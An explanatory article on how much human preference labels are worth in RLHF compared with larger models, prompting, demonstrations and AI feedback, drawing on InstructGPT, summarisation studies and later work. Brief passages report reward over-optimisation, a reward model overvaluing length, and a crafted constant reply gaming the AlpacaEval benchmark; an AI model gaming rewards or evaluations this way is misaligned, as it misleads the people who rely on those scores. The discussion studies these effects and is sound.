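# How much human preference labels are worth compared with larger models and AI feedback

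## What is a preference label, and how does it change a model?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt somebody judged better. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these labels to turn a program that predicts text into one that answers questions. Paid contractors supplied the first labels, and language models now supply many of the new ones. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In his textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert counts a contract of about half a million dollars among the smaller ones. Whether human labels are worth the money depends on the alternatives: a larger model, better instructions, example answers, or labels from another AI.

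*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a typical example. The prompt asked who the South African president is. The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred GPT-4's. The label records only that choice, so it doesn't show whether the other answer lost because its name was outdated or because its style was curt.

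As Lambert points out, the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, and a model can learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Many labeling screens also ask how strong the preference is, but most of that information is not used to train the model. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an early study by the AI company Anthropic, discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

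### From text predictor to assistant

The starting point is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. This training gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't favour a helpful reply over any other plausible continuation.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers, called demonstrations, and the model learns to imitate them. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this step when they built InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard one. The drawback of demonstrations is that somebody has to write a good answer from scratch. Liu and colleagues add that tone, politeness and creativity rarely come down to one correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two drafts than to write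 the ideal one. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert goes further and argues that people and models can often pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and a person ranks them. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, which makes 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. These pairs are not all separate judgments, because a labeler who places A above B and B above C has also placed A above C. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together. A count of "comparisons" can therefore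 overstate how much human judgment a dataset contains.

### Turning choices into scores

Further training needs a number for any answer, including answers no person has read. The reward model supplies it. Developers usually build one by taking a language model, removing its final layer and putting in a small one that outputs a single score. To fit it to the labels they need a rule that connects scores with choices, and nearly all of them use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

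$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here r is the score of an answer, and σ, the sigmoid function, converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The formula therefore predicts that if people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. As Lambert notes, only the gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing, and the zero point is a convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it so that the human-written summaries in its data have an average score of zero.

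Fitting the reward model means minimising this loss, averaged over all the labels:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred answer 2 points lower. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change its parameters the most.

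The formula greatly simplifies human preferences. Lambert objects that preferences change over time, depend on how the question is worded, and can be circular when the choice is complex. No set of scores can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Still, Anthropic's researchers found the approximation reasonably accurate when they compared it with crowdworkers' choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Reward models trained only on helpfulness labels predicted the frequencies of those choices very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels slightly underestimated how often people chose the higher-scored response. The researchers warned that the predictions become less accurate at high scores, and the next step in training pushes the model toward such scores.

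### Training against the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody reads these answers, so a limited number of human judgments can shape a much larger number of them. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of which had human labels.

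It is also where things can go wrong. The reward model only approximates what people like, and hard training against it can produce over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while people like the answers less. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

In this objective, x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and π_ref the model it started from. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the policy is to write an answer than the starting model is, averaged over the policy's answers. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, so an answer that had become a thousand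 times likelier lost about 0.35 points of reward. They used the penalty to stop the policy from settling on one kind of output and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Anthropic's researchers set β fifty times lower and suspected that they could have done without the penalty.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. This works because, for the best policy under the objective above, an answer's score equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's score from the other's.

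Later recipes have added more stages to this core. According to Lambert, the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million demonstrations, about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek R1 relied on much larger runs of this kind of reinforcement learning and added preference reward models in the final stage. In 2026, several developers train separate specialist models for different skills and then merge them into one.

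### Where an AI judge can take the person's place

The loss function requires pairs of answers with a winner, and it works the same way whoever chose the winner. A language model prompted to choose the better answer, called an AI judge, can therefore provide the labels. Replacing the human labels with the judge's, while keeping the rest of the procedure the same, is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People then contribute mainly the instructions that the judge applies, which in some systems are a written list of principles called a constitution.

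AI can also replace people at the start and end of the process. Most of Tülu 3's demonstrations came from other models, including GPT-4o, and an AI judge can do the final evaluation by deciding which of two finished assistants is better. But if similar models both label the training data and grade the result, a high grade may only mean that the policy has learned the judge's preferences. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) avoids this problem by using human annotators for the final comparison. It also reports how often the AI's labels match human ones on the same pairs, a measure called AI labeler alignment. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI labels is unknown for the newest commercial models.

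### Win rate, Elo and accuracy

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer its answers to another model's, with 50% meaning parity. It means little unless the reader knows what the model was compared with. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

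Elo points, borrowed from chess, express win rates on a scale where differences add up. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1−p)) points, so a 71% win rate is a gap of about 155 points. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one point of reward-model score equal to about 174 Elo points.

| Win rate | Gap in reward score | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
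| 62% | 0.5 | 87 |
| 71% | 0.9 | 155 |
| 73% | 1 | 174 |
| 85% | 1.7 | 301 |
| 88% | 2 | 347 |

Win rates work badly when many answers are equally acceptable, so *RLAIF vs. RLHF* measures harmlessness by the share of answers that people consider harmless.

Reward-model accuracy is the share of new human labels for which the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. It is easy to compute and appears in many papers, but Lambert describes it as "a proxy for a proxy". Developers want a good policy, and a more accurate reward model does not always produce one.

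### Why 73% can be a good score

People disagree about which answer is better, and this limits how accurate any reward model can appear. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, and labelers in a second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed with one another on 77.3%. In the summarisation study, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. These accuracies are close to the rate at which labelers agree with one another.

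Agreement between people is only a rough ceiling on a model's accuracy, though. Suppose two people agree on 73% of pairs. This could happen because everybody agrees on 46% of the pairs and the rest are coin-tosses, in which case no model can predict a new person's choices with more than 73% accuracy. Or every pair might split people 84 to 16, and then a model that always predicts the majority choice would be right 84% of the time. Real data should lie somewhere between these extremes. For 77% agreement, the highest possible accuracy is between 77% and 87%.

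The difference matters when researchers use agreement to excuse a model's errors. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts compare each pair of long research reports. The experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and the paper treats this as a practical upper bound for its model, which reached 65.7%. But the test labels were majority votes, which are steadier than individual labels. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority of three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The true upper bound is therefore probably a few points above 71.4%, which would give the model more room to improve than the paper suggests. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic-design comparisons with five raters per pair, instead uses the average share of raters who side with the majority,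 which is 74.1%. A model can beat that figure by following the majority more consistently than a single rater does, but the paper regards anything above 78% as a likely sign of leaked test data or faulty labels.

Agreement also depends on which pairs are compared and who labels them. Stiennon and colleagues found that it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other reached about 95%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. So 70% accuracy may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another, and the same is true of an AI judge's rate of agreement with human labels.

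### Three meanings of "value"

Experiments on the worth of human preference labels have used three different points of comparison, and the answers need not agree.

One way to measure the worth of preference labels is to compare them with a larger model. The experimenter trains a small model on the labels, then works out how much bigger a model without that training would have to be for people to like its answers equally well. The result is either a multiple of model size or a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same improvement.

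Another comparison is with the same model improved by a cheaper method, either a well-written prompt or fine-tuning on demonstrations. This better isolates the effect of the labels. InstructGPT learned from demonstrations before it learned from preference labels, so its lead over plain GPT-3 reflects both. Separating the two effects requires comparing it with the model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone.

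The remaining comparison is between human and AI labels, and it should keep the model, prompts and training method fixed while changing the source of the labels. Human labels could be worth a hundredfold increase in model size and still add nothing to what an AI judge provides. The early experiments could hardly test that possibility because the models of the time were poor judges. The best-known results from those experiments concern model size.

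## How did small models trained on human feedback beat much larger ones?

In 2020 and 2022, OpenAI published two experiments in which people preferred the output of a small model trained on human preference labels to that of a much larger model without that training. The small models had 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a language model learns during training. The larger models had about 13 billion in the earlier experiment and 175 billion in the later one. These differences in size, ten times in one case and over a hundred times in the other, probably overstate what the labels were worth, mainly because the results also depended on what the larger models had and hadn't learned to do.

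### Summarising Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues wanted a model that could summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They began with about 3 million posts whose writers had added their own short summary, marked "TL;DR", and filtered these down to 123,169, about two-thirds of which dealt with relationships. News articles are more commonly used to test summarisation, but the researchers found that people preferred an article's first three sentences to its official summary, which made news a weak test of a model's skill.

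The baseline and feedback models both first learned to imitate the Reddit authors' summaries. Only the feedback models then learned from 64,832 human comparisons, through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

Those comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. The labelers came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and from the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. All of them went through paid training, where they could see which summary the researchers preferred in some pairs and why. The researchers kept the people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and dismissed the weakest as the project went on. They were strict because, in an earlier project of the same kind, labelers had liked the trained model's summaries while researchers thought them poor. Because of this training and selection, "human preference" in this study largely means the researchers' own preference.

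In the final test, people compared each model's summary of a Reddit post with the one the poster had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The two models were not compared directly, but the Bradley–Terry formula estimates that people would prefer the small model's summary about 67% of the time. Size still helped after feedback training, as people preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the posters' about 70% of the time. On a scale from 1 to 7, labelers gave the top mark to 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own. The improvement was largest in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary included.

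Ten times the size did not make up for this, largely because the supervised models were trained to imitate summaries by Reddit authors. A model that wrote exactly like those authors would win about half of its comparisons with them. It can do somewhat better by always choosing the most likely words, which avoids some of the individual authors' mistakes, but nothing in its training pushes it to write better summaries than they did. Preference labels do, because they train the small model toward the judges' standards.

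A fairer comparison would have been with a model trained on good summaries that the same labelers wrote in as many hours as they spent giving feedback. The researchers left it out because it would have cost too much.

### How much of the lead was length?

The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the baselines, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To remove this advantage, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the winner of each comparison from which two models were compared and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero estimates the win rate for summaries of equal length.

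Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised one at 6.7 billion parameters. Correcting for length lowered the feedback models' win rates against the Reddit authors by about 5 points, which left the 6.7-billion-parameter model at roughly 65%. A 5-point drop would take the small model from 61% to 56%, still well ahead of the larger supervised model unless the correction raised that model's win rate a great deal.

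Some of the extra length was probably useful, because labelers were judging how well a summary could substitute for the post. But the reward model overvalued length. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

The small model's advantage also carried over to news articles, which none of the Reddit-trained models had been trained to summarise. Labelers gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback an average of 4.86 out of 7, against 4.41 for the 6.7-billion supervised model and 4.60 for a plain 6.7-billion model with example summaries in its prompt. Copying the article's first three sentences scored 6.23, partly because those summaries were much longer.

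### From summaries to any request

InstructGPT extended the same method from summaries, which have a fairly clear purpose, to whatever OpenAI's customers typed into its models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a team of about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The test measured, among other things, how well candidates recognised sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The contractors wrote about 13,000 demonstrations and ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. They invented most of the demonstration prompts themselves, but 80% of the ranked prompts came from customers. More than half of the customers' requests called for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

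OpenAI trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all starting from GPT-3 models. The extra training was cheap next to GPT-3's own. For the largest version, reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, and fine-tuning on demonstrations alone took 4.9. The original training of GPT-3 took 3,640. (A petaflop/s-day is one day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.)

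The labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model about 135 times its size. This comparison was also indirect, because the labelers compared every model with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that the small InstructGPT beat this fine-tuned model, so the result applies only to GPT-3 without fine-tuning.

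In direct comparisons between models of equal size, the model trained on human feedback beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples, 71% of the time (±4 points). To find that prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones, and they used the one that the reward model scored highest. A longer search might have found a better prompt, so the 71% is best read as the win rate against a decent one.

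Ouyang and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback had improved helpfulness more than making the model 100 times larger did. They added that this training was, at the time, a better investment than larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

### Whose preferences, and on which prompts?

The contractors who had labeled the training data also judged the finished models, so InstructGPT might have won by learning the tastes of those 40 people. OpenAI checked this with a second group of labelers, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labelers.

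This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of individual labelers. The new group could still have shared broader tastes with the old one, since both came from the same vendors and followed instructions written by the same researchers. But those instructions changed from putting helpfulness first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore won under somewhat different criteria from those it was trained on, which counts in its favour.

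Stronger evidence comes from outside OpenAI. For *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rate summaries by ten language models, with three people rating each summary. One model was a tuned version of GPT-3 with only about 350 million parameters, a five-hundredth as many as the largest GPT-3. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, given only an instruction, it scored 4.02 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 2.65 and 3.50, and often ignored the instruction and wrote something irrelevant.

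So the pattern doesn't depend on OpenAI's labelers. But when Zhang and colleagues put five example summaries into GPT-3's prompt, its scores rose to 3.95 and 4.34, level with the tiny model's. Its summaries were faithful to the article 99% of the time, compared with 88% for the tiny model given only an instruction. Most of GPT-3's deficit on this task came from not responding to the instruction, and five examples fixed that. The researchers inferred the sizes and training of OpenAI's commercial models partly from the models' names, so the experiment is better evidence about instruction tuning in general than about preference labels.

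The choice of prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training, but those customers had been using earlier InstructGPT models and wrote direct instructions that suited those models. GPT-3 users had learned to phrase requests as text for the model to continue. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

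The customers weren't typical of the public. Most had come off a waiting list that OpenAI had started with its own employees, and over 96% of the training data was in English. The labelers were contractors who had to guess from the prompt alone what a stranger had wanted, so the experiment measured what they thought would serve OpenAI's early customers.

### An opponent that had never learned to follow instructions

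A more damaging objection is that GPT-3, as a base model, often treated a request as the beginning of a document. In one example the researchers chose, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, one of them about a child with an imaginary friend. That is a reasonable way to continue a page of writing exercises, but it is useless as an answer. A much weaker model can win such a comparison just by attempting the story.

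OpenAI responded by comparing InstructGPT with versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions using other data. FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language-processing tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and used their reward model to choose the best version from each. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. The FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 did when given a good few-shot prompt.

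InstructGPT's lead therefore can't come simply from training on instructions. Ouyang and colleagues attribute it partly to the kind of task: classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. I find this explanation convincing, but it means the preference labels account for less of the lead. The GPT-3 fine-tuned on the contractors' demonstrations also beat the FLAN and T0 models, which won only 30% and 27% of their comparisons with it. Training on requests like the customers' own therefore explains part of InstructGPT's success, whatever the preference labels added. All of these models had 175 billion parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether a small InstructGPT could beat a large model with suitable instruction training.

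### What a preference leaves out

The same study's scores on public benchmarks show that the model whose answers people prefer is not always the more capable one. The table gives the scores with worked examples in the prompt, the setting that suits GPT-3 best.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 1.3B | InstructGPT 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation, % correct) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
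| WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to, % correct) | 58.7 | 64.4 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic, F1 score) | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 33.3 |
| French to English (translation, BLEU score) | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 36.8 |

The small InstructGPT scored 11 to 23 points below the large GPT-3 on every one of these tests. On most of them, it scored close to the small GPT-3 it was trained from. Human feedback made people like its answers much more, but didn't give it the knowledge or skill of a larger model.

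Feedback training could even make a model worse at some tasks. In the researchers' initial runs, the 175-billion-parameter model's score on SQuADv2 fell from 64 to 44 and its translation score from 39 to 24, when tested without worked examples. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning brought the scores back to 60 and 34. The models in the table were trained with this mixture.

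The advantage on factual accuracy is also less clear for the small model than for the large one. On tasks where answers should stick to a supplied text, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. Those figures combine all three model sizes, so they don't show whether the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT invented less than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, human raters found the small InstructGPT slightly worse than the plain GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger InstructGPT models improved.

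Even the large version could give a sensible-sounding answer that missed the point. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state, then noted that none had hard scientific evidence. The researchers suspected that labelers had rewarded cautious answers because their instructions favoured humility, and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

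Tasks with an exact answer show the importance of size most clearly. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could follow written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. An InstructGPT model with about 1.3 billion parameters succeeded 2.5% of the time. Plain GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 35.6% for the InstructGPT model of the same size. A person comparing two conversational answers might well prefer the small model's, even though it almost always failed at this task.

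Newer models show a similar split between having an ability and being pleasant to use. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave base models and their tuned versions 20 attempts at each maths problem. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. Tuning mattered much more for small models on the harder Math-500 set, where it raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 29.0% to 67.2%. Modern tuning includes far more than preference labels, so that jump can't be credited to them, but it suggests that tuning can sometimes add ability.

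### When the larger model is tuned too

Developers now routinely tune their large models too, so a small tuned model's advantage over a much larger untuned one is mostly of historical interest. It is more useful to compare a small model with a large one when both have been tuned to answer requests.

In Zhang and colleagues' ratings of summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the tuned GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 4.24 for coherence and 4.59 for relevance, ahead of the 350-million-parameter model on both. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 4.15 and 4.60, no better overall than the 6.7-billion one. Size still mattered between the two smaller models, but the largest had little chance to use its extra ability on news summaries.

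*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for 19 newer models with under 4 billion parameters. The best, including Phi-3 Mini and the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, wrote summaries comparable to those of 70-billion-parameter models. Instruction tuning helped the Llama models a lot but others, such as Qwen2, hardly at all. The researchers scored relevance and coherence by similarity to summaries written by two 70-billion-class models, so the scores can show that a small model comes close to larger ones, but not that it surpasses them.

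Size matters more on broader requests. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) compared two pairs of models in English, with safety excluded from the average scores. The tuned small models, with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 3.08, while the tuned models with 8 and 9 billion averaged 4.45. Even the base versions of the larger pair scored 4.06 when their prompt included worked examples. One weak model, EuroLLM 1.7B, accounts for much of the smaller pair's low average. Still, this is the opposite of the InstructGPT result, since base models only five to eight times as large, with a good prompt, scored higher on average than small tuned ones.

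The best case for the small model comes from *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), which further trained small, already tuned models on AI preference labels. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o scored them alongside an answer of its own. Pairs whose scores differed enough became preference labels for a DPO update. The paper then compared the models' answers with those of GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, with GPT-4o again as the judge. The win rates below are statistically corrected for answer length.

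| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o | Win rate against older GPT-4 | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 31.7% | 49.6% | 2,237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 45.3% | 70.2% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.4% | 55.2% | 1,873 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B, after | 18.4% | 38.2% | 7,506 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.1% | 41.8% | 1,464 |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama outperformed a tuned model almost nine times its size. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral improved just as clearly but still performed worse than Mixtral, a larger model in the same family, even though Mistral's answers were five times as long as before.

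The Llama result is hard to interpret because GPT-4o supplied the labels and example answers, wrote one set of opposing answers and judged the outcome. The small model may therefore have learned to write answers that GPT-4o in particular rates highly. Tsai and colleagues partly tested this by having Llama 70B score the training answers instead. The 8-billion-parameter model still beat the 70-billion one on three of four measures, with and without the length correction. But GPT-4o was still the judge, and the researchers had no record of which model supplied the example answers in that run.

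The benchmark is also somewhat suspect. Tsai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a program that gave the same specially crafted reply to every prompt reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. They also point out that another training method had already put an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 above its 70-billion counterpart on the public leaderboard, so such results are not rare there. Having human raters compare the two Llamas directly would give better evidence, as would putting the 70-billion model through the same three rounds of training, which might well restore its lead.

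## How much came from the comparisons, rather than from prompting or demonstrations?

InstructGPT was trained on two kinds of human work, written demonstrations and rankings of answers. The plain GPT-3 it beat had neither, so isolating the effect of the rankings requires comparing the versions in between. OpenAI had four versions at 175 billion parameters: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations, and InstructGPT. Labelers' choices suggest that a good prompt and the rankings each made a large difference, but the effect of the demonstrations is less clear.

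### Four versions of one model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports how often labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to each of the other versions of the same size.

| Opponent (175 billion parameters) | InstructGPT preferred | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% (±3) | 301 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71% (±4) | 156 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations | 73.4% (±2) | 176 |

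The few-shot prompt closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT without any training.

The last row gives the most direct evidence about the rankings. Both models were trained on the contractors' demonstrations, but only InstructGPT was also trained on preference labels, so a win rate of 50% would have meant the labels added nothing. The two models differed in a few other ways. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from a version trained on the demonstrations twice, with some ordinary text mixed in, while the opponent had gone through them 16 times. But when the researchers varied the starting model, the final result changed little.

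The preference labels also helped select the fine-tuned model used as the baseline. The fine-tuned models began to overfit, by the usual measure, after one pass through the demonstrations, but the researchers kept training because further passes raised both human ratings and reward-model scores. They then chose the final version by its reward-model score. Without preference labels, a team would have had to choose another way and might have ended up with a weaker model. The 73.4% may therefore slightly understate what the labels were worth.

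In the table, InstructGPT did about as well against the fine-tuned model as against the prompted one, which suggests that those two models were about equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fine-tuned model would beat the prompted one about 47% of the time, or between 40% and 55% given the margins of error. Yet Ouyang and colleagues describe fine-tuning on demonstrations as a clear improvement over prompting, based on how often each version beat the fine-tuned model.

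One likely explanation is that win rates from different pairings can't be combined accurately. The versions of GPT-3 trained on the FLAN and T0 task collections were also compared with the fine-tuned model. Combining those results with InstructGPT's 73.4% predicts that InstructGPT would beat these versions 87% to 88% of the time, but in direct comparisons it won 78% to 79%. Errors of that size make it impossible to divide InstructGPT's lead exactly among prompting, demonstrations and rankings. The 73.4% doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a direct comparison.

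### Expressing the steps as training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put a much more striking number on the same results. They wanted to compare techniques that developers apply after a model's main training, such as tool use, better prompts and fine-tuning. Since researchers test these techniques on different tasks with different scores, the paper converts every improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

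$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match this model's performance with it. If a technique improves a model as much as five times the training compute would, the gain is 5.

The researchers ran no experiments, so they usually looked for a small model with the technique that outperformed a larger one without it. The ratio of the two models' training compute then gives a lower bound on how many times more compute would be needed to match the technique. For GPT-3 models, this equals the ratio of their sizes, because OpenAI trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens of text.

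For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues estimated that prompting improved plain GPT-3 more than making it 130 times larger would have. Fine-tuning on demonstrations added a gain over prompting equivalent to a more than 30-fold increase in size, and reinforcement learning from the rankings added a more than 130-fold gain over fine-tuning. Multiplied together, the gains from demonstrations and rankings came to more than 3,900-fold. The extra computing was small compared with the original training, about 0.3% by their estimate and nearly 2% by OpenAI's own figures for the largest model.

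These factors are coarse because OpenAI tested only three model sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The only possible ratios between them are about 5, 30 and 130, which makes "more than 130" the highest result the data could give. The gap between 30 for demonstrations and 130 for rankings depends on which sizes OpenAI happened to train, so it doesn't show that rankings were four times as valuable.

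OpenAI's published results confirm the steps only in part. By the rule in the appendix of Davidson and colleagues, each factor requires a particular small model to have beaten a particular large one:

| Step | Claimed gain | Result it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | more than 130 | Prompted 1.3B model beats plain 175B model |
| Demonstrations | more than 30 | Fine-tuned 6B model beats prompted 175B model |
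| Rankings | more than 130 | 1.3B InstructGPT beats fine-tuned 175B model |

Ouyang and colleagues plot the relevant win rates but don't print the numbers, and their text mentions none of these three results. It does say that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. This is evidence that, compared with prompting alone, demonstrations and rankings together are worth more than a 130-fold increase in model size.

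The rest of the 3,900 comes from multiplying separate gains together. Taken literally, the figure means that a prompted GPT-3 would need over 5 trillion parameters to match the smallest InstructGPT, and nobody trained a model that large. The calculation also assumes that demonstrations help a 175-billion-parameter model as much as a 6-billion one, although InstructGPT's win rates at the largest size suggest that they may have added little to a good prompt there. Including the prompting step would raise the total to 507,000, which shows how quickly multiplying gains produces implausible totals. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains are much lower than the product of the separate ones, and they have little confidence in any single estimate. A footnote to their calculation gives a different product, 4 × 130 = 520.

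### Why the ratio comes out so large

A compute-equivalent gain can be enormous because a technique helps a lot or because extra size helps very little. The second explanation matters here because a larger base model is better at predicting text but isn't much more likely to treat a request as something to answer. If size barely improves the score, even a modest improvement from another source is equivalent to a huge increase in compute.

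OpenAI's benchmark results show this. Besides the preference ratings, Davidson and colleagues found a gain of more than 130 on three public benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and two summarisation benchmarks, one of news articles and one of Reddit posts. They found little or no gain on many others. The table also includes two of these, with scores for questions asked without worked examples.

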